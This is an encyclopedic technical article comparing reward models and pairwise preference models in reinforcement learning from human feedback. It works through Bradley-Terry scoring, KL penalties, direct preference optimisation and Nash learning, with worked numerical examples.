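# Preference models versus reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

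## How pairwise judgements become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a generative model, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a score for each action and learns to favour actions that score higher. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for that score. However, someone who could not define a good summary can still pick the better of two, and RLHF builds its training signal from these choices.

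RLHF grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It later became a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers requests.

Researchers disagree about what kind of model to fit to pairwise judgements. The usual method fits a reward model, which takes a prompt and one response and returns a score. A rival method fits a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that people prefer the first. The difference matters because one score per response can represent only some patterns of judgement, and because the two models suit different training goals.

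### From comparisons to a trained policy

Each data point consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label showing which response a person preferred. It is usually written $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one. The generative model being trained is called the policy and written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses $y$ for each prompt $x$.

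*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the whole sequence as OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so this method produces many comparisons with little labelling effort. One labeller's 36 comparisons are also always consistent with each other, because a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these pairs. In the last stage, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it in place of a person, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. That stage used 31,000 prompts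 and no human labels.

Other projects collected the comparisons differently. For OpenAI's earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post at a time. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a model and picked one of two replies at each turn. Those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful reply.

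Pairwise labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and in the summarisation project even the researchers agreed only 73% of the time. A model of such data therefore has to predict the probability that people will choose each response. The dispute begins with what form this probability may take.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Nearly all reward models rest on an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) then replaces each strength with the exponential of a score, $p_i = e^{r_i}$, which gives the form in general use:

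$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $y \succ y'$ means that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$. As with chess ratings, the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, and this gap equals the log-odds of the preference. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%.

To fit the scores, a developer minimises the average over the dataset of

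$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the model scores the preferred response one point above the other, the loss on that comparison is 0.31. If it scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69, and if it scores the preferred response one point below, the loss is 1.31. When people choose one response 73% of the time, the expected loss is lowest if that response scores almost exactly 1 point higher, so minimising the loss moves the score gaps towards the log-odds in the data.

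In practice the scorer is a language model with a small addition. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a dataset of human comparisons, starts from Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and adds a layer that converts the model's internal representation at the end of a response into one number. The zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the answers its contractors wrote averaged zero.

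Because the model compares two responses by subtracting their scores, the gaps between scores add up. Suppose that, for one prompt, people prefer response A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. A must then score about 1 above B, and B about 1 above C. That puts A about 2 above C, so the model must predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time, whether or not anyone has compared those two.

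Transitivity is a much weaker condition. Its weak form requires only that if A beats B and B beats C more often than not, then A beats C more often than not. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) describes two stricter forms. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time. Moderate stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 60% of the time, the lower of the two rates. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least the higher rate, 80%. Bradley-Terry implies the strong form and also fixes the exact rate, which here is 86%. A wide family of scoring models shares the strong form, as the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes, so replacing the logistic curve with another standard one does not remove it.

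People's preferences can therefore violate the model without forming a cycle. For example, A might beat B 73% of the time, B beat C 73% and A beat C only 65%. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting adjacent scores are about 0.54 apart, and the fitted model predicts 63%, 63% and 75%. It still ranks the three responses correctly, but every probability is wrong by about ten percentage points.

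### The KL penalty

If training simply maximised the reward model's score, the policy could drift towards strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a cost for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the supervised model that training started from:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ scales the penalty for it. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)]$. A response that training has made ten times more likely than it was under the reference policy loses $2.3\beta$ from its score.

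*Learning to summarize from human feedback* gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Its effect in practice depends on its weight. Bai and colleagues set the weight at 0.001 and report that the divergence was typically below 100, so the total penalty stayed under 0.1 of a score point, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% preference. They suspected that the penalty was unnecessary.

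The penalty also makes the size of score gaps matter. Training weighs each gain in score against the divergence needed to obtain it, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly but misjudges the gaps will move the policy too far or not far enough. The Bradley-Terry model also does not imply that the score itself is the right quantity to maximise. Bai and colleagues concede that they had no good reason to use it beyond precedent and simplicity, and suggest that a reward that punished bad behaviour more heavily might work better.

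### The preference model

A preference model drops the assumption that each response carries a score of its own. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define it as a function $\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that takes the prompt and both responses and returns a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. They place one condition on it, antisymmetry:

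$$\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x) = 1 - \mathcal{P}(y' \succ y \mid x).$$

If the model assigns a 73% probability to response A being preferred over response B, it must assign 27% to B being preferred over A. A network that reads the two responses in sequence may violate this, because its output can depend on which comes first. Running the network in both orders and averaging the two probabilities that A is preferred ensures that the probabilities for A and B sum to 100%.

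The fitting loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log \mathcal{P}(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$, averaged over the data. Substituting $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ for $\mathcal{P}$ gives the reward model's loss. Every reward model therefore defines an antisymmetric preference function, but many preference functions correspond to no reward model, as Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For example, ten responses to one prompt have nine independent score gaps and 45 pairs. A reward model has to derive all 45 probabilities from nine numbers, whereas a preference model may in principle set each one separately. It could fit the 73%, 73% and 65% of the earlier example exactly. The drawback is that comparisons of A with B and of B with C no longer determine anything about A and C by themselves, so the model's prediction for that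 pair has to come from the network's general ability to read text.

Munos and colleagues suggest building a preference model by prompting an existing language model to pick the better of two answers, then training it further on human comparisons. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes one intermediate design, a network that processes each response separately, as a reward model does, but represents it with a list of numbers instead of one. A fixed operation then combines two such lists into a preference score whose sign flips when the responses are swapped, so the score is always antisymmetric.

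The term "preference model" has several meanings in the literature. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) write that their "preference models" consist of "a value head that predicts a single scalar 'score'". This report calls such a model a reward model. Bai and colleagues also use "preference model" in this sense and feed the "PM score" to the policy as its reward. *WorldPM* (2025) still treats reward modelling and preference modelling as the same thing. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, instead uses the phrase for the statistical assumption that links scores to choices, such as Bradley-Terry. From here on, "preference model" means only a function of two responses.

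### Three separate choices

Advocates of each method tend to present three decisions as a package. The first is whether to learn a function of one response or of two. The second is whether to seek the policy with the highest expected score or a Nash policy, which no rival beats more than half the time. The third is whether to take comparisons from a dataset collected in advance or from responses the policy produces as it trains.

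The first two decisions can easily be made independently. Munos and colleagues trained one of their summarisers with a preference model against a fixed opponent, the supervised model from which all their policies started. Because the opponent is fixed, each response has a single average win rate against it, and training can maximise that number like any other reward, even though the preference model compares two responses.

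A developer can also do the reverse, using the Bradley-Terry formula to convert score gaps into win probabilities and then looking for an unbeaten policy under those probabilities. Without a KL penalty this gains nothing, because the highest-scoring response beats or ties with every other, so both goals select it. With a penalty the answers can differ, because a win probability flattens out as it nears 100% while a score gap keeps growing. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this difference disappears if the contest between policies is measured in log-odds instead of probabilities, because under Bradley-Terry the contest then splits into two separate problems of maximising a penalised reward.

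Methods based on either kind of model can use a fixed dataset or collect new judgements during training. For preference models, Ye and colleagues give an algorithm for finding an unbeaten policy in each case. Among reward-based methods, direct preference optimisation trains a policy directly from stored pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption, while Bai and colleagues retrained their scorer and policy roughly every week on new conversations. Crowdworkers rated the resulting assistants clearly higher than those trained on the static data. Both sets of assistants were trained with a scorer that rates one response at a time, so the gain did not come from using a preference model.

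"Fresh" data can mean new responses or new human judgements. A developer may fit a model once, on old human labels, and then use it to compare new responses from the policy. Swamy and colleagues count this as online training. They credit online training, with or without a reward model, with resistance to errors that compound over a long sequence of actions. They credit only methods without a reward model with the ability to handle cyclic preferences.

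Experiments rarely isolate one decision. If a trial compares direct preference optimisation on stored pairs with an unbeaten-policy algorithm that uses a preference model and fresh samples, the two sides differ in model, algorithm and data. A higher win rate for either side could come from any of these differences. Even when the data match, the result depends on how well each learned model fits. Munos and colleagues do not treat their own experiments as a contest between the two approaches, because the policies learned from different models and the quality of those models affects the results.

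## The case for a single reward score

Defenders of reward models can make their case without claiming that human values lie on one scale. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, describes the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, useful because it gives a simple loss. On this view, a score only has to summarise what people responded to in the kind of text they compared.

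### A formula for the best policy

One gain is that the penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few steps. For each prompt, the policy should maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of $\log[\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)] - r(x,y)/\beta$. Because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the first logarithm, which then compares $\pi$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. The values of that expression do not sum to 1, so the next step divides them by their total, $Z(x)$, to obtain a probability distribution:

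$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy gives two responses equally often and one scores a point higher. The best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% with $\beta = 0.1$. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference policy is the prior and the exponential of the reward is the evidence. A response that starts with zero probability stays at zero. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*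 (2026) points out, the best policy therefore only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce.

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a real network cannot do exactly. Computing $Z(x)$ would also require summing over every possible response. Developers therefore usually approximate $\pi^*$ with reinforcement learning.

### Direct preference optimisation

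Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids that step by using the formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one score from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy being trained and the reference policy:

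$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's loss with a log-ratio in place of the score. A developer can minimise it on stored pairs, as in any classification task, without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied scores rank incorrectly.

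Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution can represent every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, provided that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. DPO still makes the Bradley-Terry assumption, so its implied scores cannot represent a cycle of preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* distinguishes two approximations in standard RLHF: converting pairwise preferences to scores, and relying on a learned scorer for responses unlike its training data. DPO removes only the second. The survey adds that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimum, so the policy can overfit before reaching it.

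In tests on Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. These 2023 experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters. Both methods assume one score per response, so the results support DPO as a simpler way to train on scores, but they don't show whether scores are better than pairwise models.

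### Reusing the score

A separate reward model remains useful after training, for example in best-of-$n$ selection, where a system samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyses this method alongside the closed-form optimum. Scoring 128 responses takes 128 evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 8,128. A knockout tournament needs only 127 comparisons, but if the preferences contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the responses are paired.

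Rafailov and colleagues found that picking the highest-scoring of 128 responses performed nearly as well as DPO on a dialogue task, without reinforcement learning. This method requires generating 128 responses to every query. A developer who knows in advance that a deployed system will select responses this way can also adapt the score to that procedure before training the policy, as *InfAlign* (2024) proposes.

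Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that methods without an explicit reward model make such selection difficult or impossible. This claim is too strong for DPO, whose log-ratio is itself a score. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, use this log-ratio to rank test responses. Computing it requires running two language models on each response, so a small dedicated scorer may need less compute.

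Scores may also be more consistent than some alternatives. On the *RMGAP* (2026) benchmark, a reward model gave much more consistent rankings across paraphrases than language models asked to rank a whole list at once, though those language models were not trained as preference models.

Filtering a dataset by score needs more care, because comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine scores only up to an arbitrary constant, which can differ between prompts. If a developer discards every response that scores below 2, some of the discarded responses may be better than ones the developer keeps.

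Comparing answers to different prompts would fix these constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to avoid such comparisons, and in their experiments reward models trained on them selected better responses. But the labels came from other reward models, so the experiments don't show whether people can sensibly compare a good poem with a good answer about tax.

### Pooling noisy labels

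Human comparisons are scarce as well as noisy. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with the public chatbot arenas that rank whole language models. One arena collected more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in only one comparison. Estimating unrelated scores for $N$ responses from random comparisons takes at least on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but these datasets contain about $N/2$.

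A reward model avoids this by computing the score from features of the text, so a judgement on one response also affects the scores of similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted this way approaches the true reward, up to a constant, as the amount of data grows. Their theorem assumes that a true reward exists, that it varies smoothly with a fixed numerical representation of the text, that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that training gets near the best possible fit. The guarantee weakens quickly as the representation gains dimensions. With 2,000 dimensions and moderate smoothness, a million times more data shrinks the main factor in the error bound by less than 3%. The theorem therefore supports the method in principle but does not explain its success at realistic sizes.

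In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) calculate the gain from pooling more simply. They assume $K$ responses to one prompt, $n$ labels for each pair, and a probability of $\tfrac12 + r_i - r_j$ that response $i$ beats response $j$. One estimator averages only the pair's own labels. The other estimates each response's score from all $K-1$ of its pairings, then subtracts one score from the other.

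Formenti and colleagues give formulas that bound each method's largest error at 95% confidence. With 10 responses and 100 labels per pair, the bound is 19 percentage points for the pairwise estimator and 10 for the scores. With 100 responses, the bounds are 25 and 4 points. The scores' advantage grows roughly with the square root of the number of responses, $K$. Formenti and colleagues conclude that a general preference model may leave larger errors for a policy to exploit.

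The example favours the score because it assumes that a true score exists. It also compares upper bounds on error, and its pairwise estimator treats each pair separately, whereas a neural preference model can generalise from the text. When no score fits the true preferences, the pairwise estimator eventually becomes more accurate as labels are added, because more labels cannot remove the score's misfit.

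When the data do follow Bradley-Terry, statisticians have shown that fitting by maximum likelihood recovers the true scores. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reviews this work. Simulations suggest that this holds even under heavy noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random noise flipped 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend that the theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit. However, the noise came from the Bradley-Terry model itself, so it matched the method's assumptions. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that noisier labels led to markedly higher regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward. Tolerance of noise is also not unique to reward models, since Swamy and colleagues report it for their method without one.

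### Inconsistent judgements as errors

A preference model that fits its data closely also fits the annotators' mistakes. If inconsistencies in their judgments come from fatigue or haste, a reward model with a single score may be the better choice because it cannot represent them.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how a single score can fail to fit preference data exactly even when people have consistent underlying values. Its annotators attend more carefully to some comparisons than to others, which changes how strongly their choices reflect the real difference in quality. A score can fit the resulting data exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, and uneven attention generally breaks this condition.

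Suppose that careful readers would place A one point above B and B one point above C, and would therefore prefer A to C 88% of the time. If A and C are both long and readers skim them, the observed log-odds for that pair might fall from 2 to 1, so that the data show 73% for all three pairs. A preference model would learn the 73% for A against C as if it were a real preference. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels would predict about 80%, which is closer to the careful readers' 88%. But because its scores must be consistent, it would spread the error to the other two pairs, lowering those predictions from the correct 73% to about 66%.

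Consistent choices can also be wrong. If inattentive readers rely on a habit, such as favouring familiar formats or shorter answers, a single score may fit their choices perfectly. The reward model then learns the habit and will rank a worse response higher wherever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that readers noticed.

Some developers train models to make consistent judgements. *PreResQ-R1* (2025), a method for rating image quality, adds a reward that encourages transitive judgements over groups of three images. The ground truth for each image is an average opinion score, so a single ranking exists by definition. For open-ended text, whether a single ranking exists is in dispute, and treating every cycle as a mistake assumes that it does.

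### Whether the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend scores without relying on Bradley-Terry, arguing that a reward model needs to put responses in the right order but need not predict how often people prefer one to another. If the learned score always orders responses as the true utility does, it is an increasing function of that utility, and best-of-$n$ selection with either one returns the same response. They call this property order consistency and say it is enough for optimisation by sampling and for contextual bandits, problems in which a learner chooses one action in each situation.

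To connect this goal to noisy labels, Sun and colleagues assume that each response has a true utility and that annotators pick the better response at least half the time, and more often as the gap in utility widens. If annotators are right more often than not on every pair, the ordering that best predicts their labels is the true one. They also prove a lower bound on how often a model that matches the labels will match the true order.

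That bound applies only if the model disagrees with fewer than 15% of the labels. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If their errors were independent, each could have matched the true order at most about 84% of the time, so even a perfect model would disagree with at least 16% of their labels. The formal guarantee would not cover such data, though the informal argument still would.

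Sun and colleagues replace Bradley-Terry with an ordinary classifier that looks at one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's output serves as the score. They compared the two methods across more than 12,000 runs, choosing the best of 500 responses. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, and the classifiers held up better as the error rate rose towards 38%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a broader family of reward models. Objections to the logistic formula are therefore not enough to rule out scores. But Sun and colleagues used a reward model as the annotator, so a true score always existed, and their experiments did not test how a score performs when there is none.

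When training includes a KL penalty, the optimal policy depends on how far apart the scores are as well as their order. Take three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 1$. If they score 0, 1 and 2, the optimal policy produces the best one 67% of the time. If they score 0, 1 and 10, it does so more than 99.9% of the time, although the order is the same. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) uses this sensitivity by passing scores through a curve that flattens at the top, so that training gains less from improving responses that are already good.

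The gaps between scores also affect how fast a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks responses perfectly can still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. The minimum time to reach a given improvement grows with the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The paper's comparison of accurate and inaccurate reward models assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some of them, a learned reward model trained the policy better than the true reward did.

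Chittepu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave DPO information about which preferences were stronger. The variant that ordered test pairs most accurately, by about 8 percentage points over the nearest baseline, did not generate the best responses. It had improved on weak preferences at the expense of strong ones. This lends some support to using scores, because a score can record how much better one response is than another, but the ordering argument alone does not justify the sizes of the gaps.

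### Reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning

A fixed score also lets developers use existing reinforcement learning methods. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) formalize this with an interface between an ordinary learning algorithm and the people giving feedback. The interface keeps a set of reward functions that are consistent with the feedback so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for an outcome and these functions nearly agree on it, the interface returns that value without new feedback. Otherwise, people compare the outcome several times with a fixed baseline, and the interface converts the win rate to a score and discards the functions that no longer fit.

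Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm then needs as many interactions with its environment to find a nearly optimal policy as it would if it observed rewards directly. The number of human comparisons depends on how complex the possible reward functions are and on the accuracy required. It does not grow with the number of interactions.

The theorem assumes that a true reward exists and belongs to the set the interface starts with, and that the learning algorithm can tolerate small errors in its rewards. It also assumes that the link function, the curve that converts score gaps to preference probabilities, is known and never becomes too flat. Bradley-Terry satisfies this last condition, but the bound on the number of human comparisons grows with the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope. Widening the largest score gap from 1 to 10 multiplies that factor by nearly 19 million. When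 people almost always choose the same response, their choices provide very little information about how much better it is.

Wang and colleagues also show that the comparisons may not determine the best policy if the curve is unknown or if people always pick the better outcome. This result is compatible with the ordering argument because the settings differ. In general reinforcement learning, an action can have random consequences, and choosing between a safe middling result and a gamble requires knowing the gaps between rewards. A language model that only has to return its best response doesn't face that choice, so the order is enough unless a KL penalty makes the gaps matter.

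The reduction fails when there is no true reward, so Wang and colleagues instead look for a Nash policy by solving a game between two learners, each of whose rewards shift as the other changes. When preferences depend only on the final state, as they do when people judge a finished response, two copies of an existing algorithm for changing rewards can solve the game, and can do so efficiently in simple settings. The game is therefore tractable in theory, and the advantage of a score is practical. It provides a fixed target, which DPO can pursue with a classification loss on stored data.

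## The case for learning a preference model

Training is simpler with a fixed score, so a preference model is worth learning only if the score loses something important. Munos and colleagues argue that a score cannot represent some patterns of preference, that maximising it favours a single answer even when people disagree, and that its values depend on which responses people happened to compare. They propose changing both the learned model and the training target, but some of their examples support only one of these changes.

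### The preference game

To compare two policies, draw a prompt, let each policy write a response, and ask the preference model how likely people are to prefer the first. The average over many prompts and responses is the first policy's win rate against the second:

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'}\big[\mathcal{P}(y \succ y' \mid x)\big].$$

This defines a game. One player chooses $\pi$ to raise the number and the other chooses $\pi'$ to lower it. Munos and colleagues look for the policy whose worst result against any opponent is as good as possible:

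$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. Let $v$ be the win rate that a player can guarantee when the opponent sees the chosen policy and replies to it. The game is symmetric, so a player who replies second can hold the opponent to $v$ and keep $1 - v$. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem states that moving second gives no advantage in a game like this if players may randomise. Hence $v = 1 - v$, and $v$ is one half. If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

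Randomising is essential when preferences are cyclic. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. A policy that always gives the same response loses two-thirds of its contests against the response that beats it. A policy that gives each response a third of the time wins half its contests against each response, and therefore against any mixture of them. A language model is already a probability distribution over responses, so it can randomise in this way without modification.

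The idea predates its use in language models. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), which studies learning from comparisons between actions, calls the solution a von Neumann winner, and Swamy and colleagues call it a minimax winner. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes two-player games as the most common way to formalise alignment problems in game theory.

In practice each player also pays for moving away from the reference policy:

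$$\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi') - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Munos and colleagues prove that a game with the penalty has exactly one Nash policy, whereas a game without it can have several. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* contains a compact version of the argument. If the opponent's policy is held fixed, a player faces an ordinary penalised reward problem in which a response's reward is its win rate against that opponent. This problem has one optimal policy, and any other policy scores lower by $\beta$ times its divergence from the optimal one. Suppose $v$ and $w$ are both Nash policies. Each is optimal against itself, so $w$ scores $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(w \| v)$ against $v$, and $v$ scores $\tfrac12 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(v \|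 w)$ against $w$. The two scores must sum to 1, so both divergences are zero and $v$ and $w$ are the same policy.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the Nash policy:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)}{\beta}\right).$$

*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the reward-based optimum in matching notation, with the score $r(y)$ where this formula has the win rate $\mathcal{P}(y \succ \pi^*)$. The win rate depends on $\pi^*$, so the policy appears on both sides of the formula. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this dependence is simple, because the equilibrium's log-probabilities equal the reference policy's plus a term linear in the opponent's policy. Finding the equilibrium still takes an iterative algorithm.

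The penalty also weakens the guarantee. Another policy may beat the penalised Nash policy more than half the time in comparisons without the penalty, but only if it diverges further from the reference policy. Its win rate can exceed one half by at most $\beta$ times the extra divergence.

### Expressivity

A score cannot represent a cycle because it would have to satisfy $r(A) > r(B)$, $r(B) > r(C)$ and $r(C) > r(A)$ at once. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no pair is tied and there are no cycles, some score ranks the majority's choice higher in every pair. The responses can then be ordered so that each beats all those after it, and any decreasing sequence of scores will work. They also show that checking for cycles of three is enough. In a longer cycle that starts A, B, C, either C beats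 A, which makes a cycle of three, or A beats C, and removing B leaves a shorter cycle.

Nobody has to be inconsistent for a cycle to appear. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rate three responses and always choose the one they rate higher:

| Response | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| $y_2$ | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| $y_3$ | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each of the three people has a clear ranking, yet two of them prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons gives all three responses the same score, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of the true 67%. The example shows that combined preferences can form a cycle even when every annotator is consistent, though how often this happens with real judgements is an empirical question.

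Preferences between policies can form a cycle even when a score ranks the individual responses perfectly. Suppose that the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and that everybody always prefers the larger one. A policy that picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9 beats one that picks evenly among 1, 6 and 8 in five contests out of nine. By the same margin, the 1, 6, 8 policy beats one that picks evenly among 3, 5 and 7, and the 3, 5, 7 policy beats the 2, 4, 9 policy. No score for whole policies can predict all three results. The cycle matters only when training has to choose from a limited set of policies, because otherwise training can reach the policy that always answers 9, which beats every other.

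Munos and colleagues build their most surprising example on such a limit. Three responses have scores of 0, $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ and $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and people choose between them exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts. They prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ 90% of the time, $y_2$ to $y_3$ 82% of the time and $y_3$ to $y_1$ 67% of the time. If the policy is free, it should always give $y_2$, whichever target it pursues. Now allow only policies that give $y_1$ exactly twice as often as $y_2$. These have the form $(2t,\, t,\, 1-3t)$, with $t$ between 0 and one third, and their expected score is

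$$t \log 9 + (1 - 3t)\log 2 = \log 2 + t \log\tfrac{9}{8}.$$

This rises with $t$, so the highest-scoring policy is $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13, 0)$. Its expected score is 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving $y_3$. But if people compare the two policies directly, the one that always gives $y_3$ wins with probability

$$\tfrac23 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{2}{11} = \tfrac{50}{99}.$$

It also beats every other policy in the allowed set. The two targets give different results because only the average takes into account how far ahead $y_2$ is. The whole of $y_2$'s high score counts towards the average, which makes up for the frequent appearances of $y_1$, whereas a head-to-head win counts only once, whatever the margin.

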